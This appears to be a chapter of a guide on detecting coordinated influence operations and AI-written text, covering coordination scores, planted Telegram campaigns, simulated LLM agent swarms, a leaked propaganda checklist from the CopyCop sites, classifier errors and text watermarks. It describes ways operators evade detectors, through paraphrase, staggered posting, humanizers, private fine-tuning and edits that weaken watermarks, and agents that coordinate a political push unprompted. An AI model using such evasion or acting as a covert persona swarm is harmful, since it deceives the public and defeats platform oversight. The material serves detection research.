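The combined score that Antonakaki and Ioannidis computed for their Telegram channels and Reddit communities is called the Synthetic Narrative Coordination Score. It draws on 353,223 records from 2023 to 2026, and the formula is:

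score = 0.25 × (H + B + R − D)

H stands for similarity of meaning among a source's own messages, B for bursts of posting, R for repeated phrases and D for range of vocabulary. For R, the researchers compared each source's 100 most frequent three-word phrases with those of the other sources. Each measure runs from 0 for the source that scores lowest in an event to 1 for the one that scores highest.

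According to the paper's summary, the pro-Russian channel IntelSlava ranked first in four of the six events, with scores of 0.45 to 0.60. But in the detailed results for one of those four, diplomacy over Ukraine under Trump, the top channel is wartranslated, which translates material from the front line and scored 0.627.

The score's accuracy is unknown because the researchers had no reliable labels for these sources and did not check it against known operations. They judged it by whether its rankings made sense and stayed stable across events. But stable rankings could also reflect a channel's writing habits, which persist whether or not it coordinates with anyone. The score also compares each source only with the others in the same event, so some source always ranks highest.

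A more serious problem is that only one of the score's components, R, compares sources with one another. H, B and D each describe a single source. During the war in Ukraine, r/CredibleDefense, a Reddit community about defence, had a higher H than any of the Telegram channels, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute to its members' military vocabulary. Posting times were no better as a sign of cooperation, since all six Telegram channels were active in 21.5% of the six-hour periods, although some support Ukraine and others support Russia. The score may help an analyst decide which channels to read first, but a high value is weak evidence that anyone is acting together.

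### When every message is a fresh paraphrase

An operator who once posted the same slogan from 50 accounts can now have a language model write 50 versions, which removes the copied text that many detectors look for. The TeleTwin study measured how much else an operator can hide by planting campaigns in real data, so that their members were known exactly.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel from March to August 2025. They added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to their copy of the data. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts a day that pushed a fictional claim, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor.

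They ran five detectors on 20 versions of the campaign. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Easy case | AUC | Hard case | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel paraphrases | 0.36–0.53 |
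| The same link within an hour | Posts carry a link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About 0.5 |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | Channels post within five minutes of one another | 0.95–0.97 | Channels spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording within six hours | Paraphrases that name an invented organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours, from embeddings | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

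The first three detectors each caught the behaviour they were built for and little else. An operator could defeat all three with almost no extra work by rewording the posts, staggering them and leaving out the link. The detector based on similarity of meaning did much better. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

Quiet campaigns are the main difficulty, and the AUC overstates how well they can be detected. When each channel made one vague claim a day in its own borrowed voice, the AUC was 0.87, but on average only 3% of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign, so an analyst who checked those ten would usually have found none of its channels. The campaign channels ranked above most real channels but below those that naturally resemble one another, such as channels that relay the same news agencies.

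Timing is useful evidence only when the operator is careless. Targets may be harder to disguise, because accounts used to sway a particular debate have to keep returning to the same politicians, forums or websites. Accounts may also share infrastructure. Fifty accounts with different writing styles may still log in through one server or depend on the same posting software. Platforms can often see this, though outsiders rarely can. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend looking at accounts' histories, their changing positions in the network and who influences whom. They did not test these signals, so it is still unclear how well the signals would work against a careful operator.

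### Simulated campaigns and the case for AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because existing detectors look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, and a swarm of AI agents could avoid this similarity. Each agent could have its own slang, photograph and posting rhythm. The swarm could also try many messages, measure the response and spread the versions that work, or learn to imitate the statistical pattern of a genuine protest. One operator might run thousands of these personas. They present much of this as a projection and suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms, since real ones are hard to study.

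*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulation of this kind. Ten AI agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 others, whose profiles came from real Twitter users. In one version the ten were given only their goal. In another they were also told who their teammates were, and in the most organised version they held regular discussions to agree on a strategy. No human directed them in any version.

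The agents coordinated readily. When they knew who their teammates were, 96% of their reposts were of one another's posts, compared with 82% when they did not. The overlap in what they reposted rose from 0.28 with only a shared goal to 0.35 with joint planning, compared with 0.11 for ordinary agents. On several measures, knowing their teammates had nearly as much effect as planning together.

The most useful result for detection is that the agents' posts were already very similar before they knew about one another. Their average text similarity was 0.89 with only a shared goal and 0.91 with joint planning, against 0.61 to 0.63 for the ordinary agents. Their shared instructions produced nearly all of the similarity, so comparing texts could hardly have shown whether the agents communicated. The simulation offers only limited evidence about swarms that hide, because nobody asked these agents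 to avoid detection. Orlando and colleagues measured the traces of coordination but did not test whether a detector could find the agents in a realistic crowd.

Simulating a realistic crowd is itself difficult. In another part of the TeleTwin study, a language model played 100 Telegram channels, which reacted to real posts from 20 official and state-media channels. When the researchers added campaigns to this simulated Telegram, every detector failed. The detector based on similarity of meaning had perfectly identified comparable campaigns in the real data, but its AUC fell to about 0.6 in the simulation. The main reason was that the ordinary simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels do on the detector's scale, so a campaign no longer stood out.

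Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could move in the same direction as more people write with language models. In their simulation, some ordinary channels also began to repeat the campaign's claims, and the detector then flagged many of them as members. A successful campaign can therefore be hard to distinguish from the people it persuades. *IO Factory* runs up to 100,000 agents and compares each campaign with a matching run without operators, but a larger simulation does not solve these problems by itself. The paper measures the campaign's influence only inside the simulation and leaves checks against the real world to later work.

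Investigators have mostly seen real operators use cruder methods. Orlando and colleagues note that past campaigns generally relied on simple tactics, such as having accounts post at the same time, flood a hashtag and repost one another. The operations that OpenAI described in 2026 used ChatGPT alongside copied articles and local employees, and were not self-directing swarms. There are exceptions, such as a network of automated accounts, cited in the TeleTwin study, that posted model-written text.

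Coordination does not guarantee influence either. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread in the British election data. They then simulated how messages spread through retweet networks from operations that a platform had exposed, and the results varied widely. In several cases, the operation's accounts spread messages at least as well as an equal number of the network's most central accounts. But the data contained the operations' full histories and only parts of other users', which may have made the operations look more central than they were.

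All of this evidence comes from detected operations, and a swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues fear would be among the least likely to appear in it. The TeleTwin results are convincing on their narrower point that evasion takes few resources, but there is much less evidence that autonomous swarms are already common. An investigator should still try the simple tests first, because many operators are careless, but finding nothing does not show that the accounts are acting independently.

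### What a flag means when operations are rare

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and one operation runs 2,000 of them. That is 0.2%, about the same share as in the Hong Kong data. A detector has 80% recall and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the operation | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Innocent | 998,000 | 9,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,580 |

The precision is 1,600 / 11,580, or about 14%. Roughly six of every seven flagged accounts are innocent, even though the detector correctly passes 99% of innocent accounts. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would remove most of the operation along with nearly 10,000 ordinary users.

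In a test with 2,000 operation accounts and 2,000 innocent ones, the same detector would flag 1,600 operation accounts and 20 innocent ones, a precision of almost 99%. Published results often come from samples that are closer to this mix than to a real platform's. One study that Smith, Ehrett and Warren cite used between 2 and 25 authentic accounts for each inauthentic one, and in Orlando and colleagues' simulation one agent in five belonged to the campaign. By contrast, Twitter estimated that the Russian operation of 2016 produced about 0.74% of election-related tweets. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of operation accounts in the test.

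Lowering the false positive rate helps most. At 0.1%, the detector would flag 998 innocent accounts and its precision would rise to 62%. A second test can also help. If it had the original detector's error rates and made its mistakes independently, running it on the 11,580 flagged accounts would leave 1,280 operation accounts and about 100 innocent ones, for a precision of 93%.

Independent mistakes are unlikely, though, because people who post the same links as their friends also tend to use the same hashtags and be online at the same time. If the second test kept 30% of the innocent accounts instead of 1%, about 3,000 would remain and the precision would be only 30%. It is better to choose a second test that uses different evidence, such as login records, and to have people check a random sample of the flagged accounts before anyone acts on the list.

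### Activists, fans and operations that nobody caught

Innocent users are more likely to end up on such a list if they have organised with others. If 150 members of the town's cycling club agreed to support the car charge online at six o'clock, using a message from the club's website, they would all post the same text and link within the same minute, and almost every test in this section would flag them. The finding would be correct, because the members did act together, but it would not be evidence of fake accounts or a hidden sponsor. Fans who push a singer's name up the trending list leave similar traces, as did the teenagers who reserved tickets for the Tulsa rally.

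People can also act alike without arranging it, as they do with memes and viral hashtags. Di Marco and colleagues therefore call the accounts in their British data "coordinated" but not "inauthentic", since the data could not show whether the accounts were genuine. Investigators would be sensible to make the same distinction. The analyst would need separate evidence to show that the cycling club's accounts were deceptive, such as invented identities or one person behind many accounts. Public organising, real names and long histories unrelated to the charge would be evidence against deception.

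A detector can also wrongly flag channels from some political communities far more often than others. In the TeleTwin study, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the quietest campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compared wording, by contrast, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the war between Iran and Israel. Eight channels are too few to give a precise rate, but a platform that looked only at the average error would have missed these differences between communities.

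Researchers can measure a detector's errors only if they know which accounts took part in an operation, and they usually take this information from the platforms. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) combines the accounts from 26 operations that a platform had exposed with about 303,000 comparison accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days. Such datasets let researchers compare detection methods, but the labels in both groups contain errors. Some comparison accounts may belong, for example, to a cryptocurrency spammer who used a popular hashtag. A detector that correctly finds the spammer's network then gets a worse score, because each of those accounts counts as a false positive. In the operation group, posts that a hijacked account made before the hijacking are labeled as part of the operation.

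How researchers gather data can also skew a detector's results. Seckin and colleagues had the operations' complete histories, which sometimes covered years, but only up to 100 posts per comparison account. A detector trained on these data might learn to recognise long records instead of coordinated behaviour. The comparison accounts also covered a median of only 31% of each operation's hashtags, and accounts that used no hashtags may have no proper counterpart.

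Undiscovered operations can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Smith, Ehrett and Warren point out that if their method finds accounts in an operation that Twitter missed, these are counted as errors. But missed accounts can also inflate recall. If Twitter caught 500 careless accounts and missed 500 careful ones, a detector that finds 400 of the careless accounts and none of the careful ones has a measured recall of 80% but a true recall of 40%.

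One partial remedy is to train a detector on some operations and test it on others. *IOHunter* (Minici and colleagues, 2025) included tests of this kind with operations from six countries and reported better results than earlier methods. This guards against a detector that has only memorised one operation's habits. It can't show how well the detector would work against operators who have learned to avoid the behaviour that exposed earlier operations to platforms.

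## Establishing that a model wrote the texts, and which one

Suppose the analyst in the town finds that some of the 80 new accounts act together, and wants to know whether a language model wrote their posts. Unlike a model's provider, she has no logs or watermark key to check. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, sorts the techniques into five groups. Four, including watermarks, metadata and logging, require someone to mark or record the text in advance. She can use only the fifth, which is to look for signs of a model in the text itself.

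These signs differ greatly in strength. The strongest are instructions to the model left in a published article, where any reader can see them. Recycled passages come second because they are also easy to check but have more innocent explanations. A test in which other models rewrite the text ranks third, followed by the scores of trained classifiers. The weakest sign is the use of words that models overuse, which proves very little about one text but can be informative across ten thousand.

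Researchers tried several of these methods on a group of French websites. Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that spreads much of its material through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. Two organisations exposed the French sites in 2025: VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 articles from 84 of the sites. They compared these with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the same twelve months, taken from 12 sources of the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. The campaign's sites were already disappearing, so the researchers collected whatever was still online.

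### Instructions left in published articles

A model that rewrites an article may add a remark to the person who asked for it. If nobody reads the result before publication, the remark goes online too. Icard and colleagues had another language model search the campaign's articles for such leaks, and it found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. It gave each flagged article a single label:

| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
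|---|---|---|
| Comment on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron |
| Persona | 81 | A claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience |
| English in a French article | 42 | "Toutef however", which runs the two languages together |

Together these make up 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. A comment on the task is very strong evidence that a model wrote the text, because a journalist has no reason to write one. The other types need more care, because most of the persona cases came from one website, and one of the English examples, an invitation to subscribe to the latest posts, could have come from the site's blogging software. Icard and colleagues did not check the labels against human judgements, so they call the counts approximate. Investigators using this method should read every hit and run the same search on the comparison articles to see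 how often it flags human writing.

One article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with a checklist on which the model had reported its compliance with ten instructions:

1. Extract the source article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different but keep its substance and characters.
4. Do not mention other media.
5. Condemn Emmanuel Macron.
6. Condemn Volodymyr Zelensky.
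7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them.
9. Talk about Vladimir Putin positively.
10. Do not write about people whom the source does not mention.

The checklist shows what the operator wanted, which no classifier could have recovered. Its fourth point lists outlets that the model had removed, such as the magazine *Le Point*. These names could help an investigator find the source article.

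Icard and colleagues argue that the operators used one fixed set of instructions across the campaign. They reproduce only one full set, so their argument depends partly on whether the other articles appear to follow it. Several measurements are consistent with this. On average, 11% of the sentences in a campaign article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the press articles, as expected if the model had been instructed to leave out other media. The campaign's articles were also more subjective, and they grew more negative towards the end. One, for example, blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles. But human propagandists could have followed the same ten instructions, so these measurements are better evidence of a common editorial line than of a model. The researchers did not test whether the articles followed the instructions about Putin and about unmentioned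 people.

A leak can also be fake. Somebody might paste a chatbot's stock reply into a post as a joke, or to make an opponent look like a bot. That is unlikely to explain leaks on 50 websites, but an investigator who has only one post with a leak has to consider it. The absence of leaks doesn't prove that people wrote the texts, since an operator can delete leaks in a few seconds per article.

### Recycled passages

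Icard and colleagues also removed duplicate articles and counted how many sentences each remaining article shared with another in its collection. Nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the press articles.

This is good evidence that supposedly separate outlets had the same producer, but weaker evidence that the producer was a model, because a person can copy and paste. Article length may explain a little of the difference. The median campaign article had 14 sentences and needed eight shared ones to count as recycled, while the median press article had 18 and needed ten. Recycled text is better evidence of a model when it includes a leak, for example if several sites publish the same claim to 30 years of expertise.

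Operators can avoid repeating sentences across messages by having a model paraphrase each message, as in the TeleTwin tests. Alethea's *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns* describes a real network of at least 400 X accounts that used this technique, which Alethea calls "PromptPasta".

### Asking models to rewrite the text

When a model rewrites a text, it usually changes human writing more than AI writing. In *Raidar*, Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) use this difference to detect AI writing. Their explanation is that AI text already follows the patterns a model would produce, so there is less to change.

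The investigator gives the text to a model with an instruction such as "Rewrite this text in French". Software then computes the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the new version. Turning "cars" into "carts" takes one edit. The score also allows for length:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer version)

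If the longer version has 1,500 characters and the edit distance is 450, the similarity is 0.70. If the edit distance were 750, the similarity would be 0.50 and the text would look more like human writing.

The test is too weak to judge a single news article. Mao and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The test scored 95 on computer code and 82 on abstracts of scientific papers, but only 60 on news. Labelling every text as AI-written would score 67 in a sample that was half AI-written. The four other detectors in the comparison scored even lower on news.

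Operators can also try to defeat the test. Telling a model to write abstracts that another model would heavily revise lowered the score from 82 to 51. Training the test on texts from several different prompts raised the score to 93, so evasion is less of a problem if the investigator has anticipated it.

Icard and colleagues avoided judging single articles by comparing averages across the two collections. Insikt Group had already named three versions of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta publishes for anyone to download. If one of them wrote the campaign's articles, it should change those articles less than it changes the press articles. The researchers tried these three models and four others, using seven rewriting instructions with each:

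| Model that did the rewriting | Did Insikt Group suspect it? | How much it changed the campaign's articles, compared with the press |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | Less |
| Dolphin, based on Llama 3 | Yes | Less |
| Lexi, based on Llama 3 | Yes | Less |
| Mistral | No | Less, with the clearest difference of all |
| Zephyr, based on Mistral | No | Less |
| Qwen | No | No significant difference |
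| Gemma | No | More |

All three Llama models and both Mistral models passed the test, and Mistral showed the largest difference. The result supports Insikt Group's suspicion of Llama but gives little reason to favour Llama over Mistral. Icard and colleagues accept that either family, or both, may have been involved.

A family match is weaker than an identification for other reasons. The test was designed to let one model detect another's writing. When Mao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the rewriting, they detected abstracts by Llama 2 better than abstracts by GPT-3.5 itself, with F1 scores of 98 and 82. Few changes therefore suggest that a model wrote the text, but not necessarily the model doing the rewriting. An investigator can test only the candidates on a list, and one of them will rank first even if the model that wrote the texts is missing. Icard and colleagues needed an average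 of 95.5 hours of computing on a specialised chip for each candidate, which keeps the list short.

Gemma changed the press articles less than the campaign's, so anyone who had used only Gemma might have concluded that the newspapers were the ones using AI. The collections evidently differed in something besides authorship that affects the score, perhaps style or sources. The difference in scores between the collections was small, explaining about 2% of the variation on one standard measure. It was statistically significant partly because there were about 5,000 articles.

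A better test would use texts of known origin. Each candidate model could rewrite the same 200 press articles according to the leaked checklist, and the investigator could then see how often the test identified the right model. If it often confused Llama with Mistral, the investigator should report only that a model from one of those families probably wrote the articles under investigation.

The case for Llama relies more on evidence that Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found outside the articles. Insikt Group believes that John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely runs the sites. Dougan had talked publicly about training Western models on articles from the Russian news agency TASS, and had mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. A television interview showed one of his scripts calling Ollama, a program for running models on a user's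 own machines.

One leaked reply also gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, as January 2023. Insikt Group gives Llama's cutoff as March 2023 and notes that the cutoffs in models' replies are often inexact. Insikt Group named Dolphin and Lexi because they were the two most popular uncensored versions. The evidence for Llama is fairly good, but the choice of those two versions is largely a guess.

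### Classifiers and their errors

Some detectors are classifiers that learn from thousands of labelled texts which features distinguish AI writing from human writing. Others need no such training and measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Both kinds produce a score, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that, unlike a plagiarism checker, they cannot identify a source text that would confirm it.

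On longer texts that are entirely human or entirely AI, the best commercial detectors can be very accurate, probably more so than the rewriting test. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts, and neither flagged any, though with a sample of that size the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT and also found few false positives when only the label "AI" counted. Including "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. An investigator should therefore decide which labels count before running the detector.

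Short texts are much harder. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set each detector's threshold on 200-token passages, aiming to flag 5% of human text. At ten tokens, the same threshold made a detector called Binoculars flag 29.4% of human text. Its score is essentially an average over the tokens, and an average of ten varies more than an average of 200, in the same way that ten coin tosses are more likely than 200 to come out 70% heads. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, the false positive rate at n tokens is:

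false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 2.33 for a 1% rate. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens would flag about 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. But the typical score sometimes changes with length. Short human passages score lower on a simpler detector that measures only how probable the words are, so it flagged just 1.0% of human text at ten tokens.

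Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 10.5% of AI passages at ten tokens and 59% at 200. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2 on a ten-token post and about 12 on a 200-token passage. The town's analyst could join each account's posts into a longer text, but she would have to set the threshold using joined posts from accounts she knows are human.

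Short texts and translations add further difficulties. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when the researchers cut them to 50 words, because the AI texts were generally shorter and the detector had learned to associate brevity with AI. With a stricter threshold, it still flagged 7.9% of machine translations from Russian. Flagging these translations is correct if the question is whether a machine chose the Kazakh words, but may be an error if the question is whether a machine wrote the original. A small news site that openly translates agency reports could therefore look like part of a campaign that rewrites them.

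Evidence is mixed on how often detectors mistake non-native writers' work for AI text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98% of English test essays by Chinese students. The detectors rarely flagged native speakers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing service. They treated the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as free of AI. False positive rates on these ranged from 0.0% to 100%, and a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa flagged 93.1%.

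These figures show that the verdict can depend on the choice of detector. Binoculars, which had the 0.0% rate, did very badly on ten-token passages in the other study. Because Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, the figures don't show how much of the error comes from writing in a second language. After professional human editors corrected the manuscripts, the share that the detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the share that MAGE flagged fell from 16.7% to 7.6%.

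Detectors also flag people who use AI only to polish their own writing, and can miss AI text that has been deliberately disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly AI-edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. More than 96% of AI rewrites got past both detectors after treatment with a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could recognise the posts when the researchers assumed knowledge of the model that wrote them, but did far worse when an attacker had fine-tuned a model and kept it private. Dougan said he wanted to do this kind of fine-tuning, so a detector's failure to flag a CopyCop article would be weak evidence that a person wrote it.

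### Estimating the AI share of a large collection

It is much easier to estimate how much of a large collection is AI text than to say which texts are. Suppose the council has 10,000 sentences from letters about the car charge. In letters from before chatbots, 2% of sentences contained the word "crucial". When the analyst asks a chatbot to write similar letters, 12% do, and in the new letters 5% do. If α is the share of AI sentences, then:

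5% = (1 − α) × 2% + α × 12%

This gives α = (5 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 30%. If the sentences were independent, random variation would put the estimate between about 26% and 34%.

The word is much weaker evidence about any one sentence. Of the 500 sentences that contain "crucial", 360 would come from the chatbot and 140 from people. An investigator who accused everyone who used the word would be wrong 28% of the time and would miss 88% of the AI sentences. These errors largely cancel out in the total, because the calculation needs only the overall rates.

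Researchers use many words at once. The method in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) computes how probable each sentence's words would be in human writing, P(xᵢ), and in AI writing, Q(xᵢ). It then looks for the α that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising:

log[(1 − α)P(x₁) + αQ(x₁)] + … + log[(1 − α)P(xₙ) + αQ(xₙ)]

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tests of this approach estimated the AI share with an error below 3.5%. The approach is less suited to individual texts. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, a word-based method classified 93.2% of texts correctly and a trained classifier 99.7%.

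A large collection reduces random error but does not correct a bad baseline. If people in the town now use "crucial" in 3% of their sentences, perhaps because they have picked it up from chatbots, the estimate falls from 30% to 22%. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) checks for this problem in academic papers by comparing estimates based on one general baseline with estimates based on a separate baseline for each country and field. It also runs the method on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, when the AI share should be close to zero. The analyst could run the same test on letters the council received in 2021. If the method finds 10% AI text in those, its estimate for this year's letters is probably too high.

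An investigator who doesn't know how the suspected model writes can still look for excess vocabulary, meaning words that appear more often than earlier years would predict. If earlier years predict "crucial" in 2% of sentences and it appears in 5%, something new has put it into at least 3% of them. The cause could be a chatbot, or it could be a newsletter or a minister's speech that many people are quoting. Excess vocabulary is stronger evidence of a model when it includes many words unrelated to the subject.

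### What authorship leaves open

Suppose the analyst finds a leaked chatbot reply in a post against the car charge. The leak is nearly conclusive evidence that a model was used, but the person who posted it could be part of a campaign or a shopkeeper who writes poorly and asked for help.

The French sites were deceptive because they posed as news outlets, and would have been just as deceptive if people had written every article. The checklist also doesn't show who gave the orders, since anyone can download Llama 3 and type ten instructions into it. Insikt Group connected the sites to Dougan and to Russian military intelligence using hosting records, Dougan's statements, and findings by the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury.

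## Checking a text with the provider's watermark detector

The classifiers in the previous section classify a text by its style. A watermark detector instead looks for a pattern that a provider put into its model's text, so it can provide stronger evidence of whether that provider's models wrote the text, but no evidence about other providers' models. Since August 2026, European Union law has required AI companies to mark the text that their new systems write, and outside investigators can apply to use some of the detectors. The analyst in the town with the planned car charge might qualify for access as an independent researcher.

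### Counting green words

The red-green scheme, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, is the easiest to follow. Before the model picks each token, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses this output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size. The split changes with the preceding token, so no word is always green.

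The software then makes the green words somewhat more probable. After "The new dam will", the model in the first section gave "bring" a probability of 20% and "provide" 15%. Suppose "provide" is green, "bring" is red, and the green words have a total probability of 50%. If the software doubles the weight of every green word and rescales the total to 100%, "provide" rises to 20% and "bring" falls to about 13%. The model can still choose either word, but the probability that the next word is green has risen from 50% to about 67%.

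Anyone with the key can rebuild the splits from the text alone, without running the model, and count the green tokens. The detector compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, n is the total number of tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose a letter to the council has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, and γ is 0.5. An unmarked text of that length would have 100 green tokens on average, so z = 30 / √50, or about 4.2. Under the normal approximation, an unmarked text would score at least this high about once in 90,000 times. A provider that set its threshold at this score and checked a million unmarked texts would get about 11 false hits.

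This calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss. If a letter repeats one sentence ten times, it also repeats that sentence's green words, so a detector should count each repeated sequence only once. The same applies to passages copied from one post to another when an account's posts are joined into one text.

### SynthID-Text's tournaments

The red-green scheme changes the model's probabilities, but SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind published in 2024, can leave them unchanged and control the random draw instead. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens, generally four of them, to compute a g-value of 0 or 1 for each candidate. It selects the candidate with the higher value and breaks ties at random. The full method starts with more candidates and narrows them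 down over several rounds, with new g-values in each.

The g-values favour no word in general, so each word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike when the key is fixed. Software can reduce this effect by varying the seed, the number that starts the random draw. The effect matters to anyone who uses a chatbot's repeated answers as a baseline for similarity.

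The detector recomputes the g-values and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. For marked text with a single round, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the expected value as:

expected g-value = 1/2 + (1 − C) / 4

C is the probability that both candidates are the same word, which is the sum of the squared word probabilities. If the candidates are the same, the g-value has a 50% chance of being 1. If they differ, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them has a g-value of 1. With four equally likely words, C is 0.25 and the expected g-value is 0.69. If one word has a 98% probability and another has 2%, C is 0.96 and the expected g-value is 0.51.

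Factual text carries little watermark signal because it leaves little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark key has no influence on it. Sums and most computer code leave similarly little choice.

### Length and editing

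A weak signal takes much more text to detect. In the council letter, 65% of the tokens were green, 15 percentage points above chance. A more factual letter with 55% green tokens would be only five points above chance, so it would need nine times as many tokens, or 1,800, to reach the same z.

Editing a text weakens the watermark more than the number of changed words suggests. If each g-value depends on the four preceding tokens, replacing one token spoils its own g-value and those of the next four. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that, for random replacements, the share of g-values that survive is (1 − δ)⁵, where δ is the share of tokens replaced. Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the g-values intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. The detector cannot separate the intact values from the spoiled ones, so the spoiled ones dilute the average.

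OpenAI's tests of a different watermark, textGrain, show a similar decline. According to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 92% of unedited 400-token passages. The rate fell to 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% after changes to 25% of them.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The table compares their results with OpenAI's, at a false positive rate of 1%:

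| Watermark and text | Found at 200 tokens | Found at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, passages on subjects such as psychology (OpenAI's test) | About 80% | About 95% |
| SynthID-Text, answers to open-ended questions (Nemecek and colleagues' test) | 39% | 56–59% |

The tests used different models and texts, so the table doesn't show which watermark is better. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple average of the g-values, though Google's software includes a trained detector too. On code, their detector did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.57. At least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

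textGrain may have a particular weakness with predictable text. It leaves part of each word choice to ordinary chance, which keeps answers varied but weakens the link between the key and the words. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compare it with Gumbel-max, an older method in which the key settles the whole draw. Take a text of 10,000 tokens in which the model's first choice has a probability of about 97.5% at every step. Their formulas imply that about 40% of the tokens must still carry the textGrain mark for reliable detection, compared with about 6% for Gumbel-max. These figures are rough, because the formulas describe the trend as texts become very long. They also don't contradict OpenAI's claim that textGrain matched or exceeded SynthID-Text in its own tests, since the comparison is with a different method.

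### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and to make them detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable as far as technically feasible. The rule exempts standard editing that does not substantially change the user's input. A later amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

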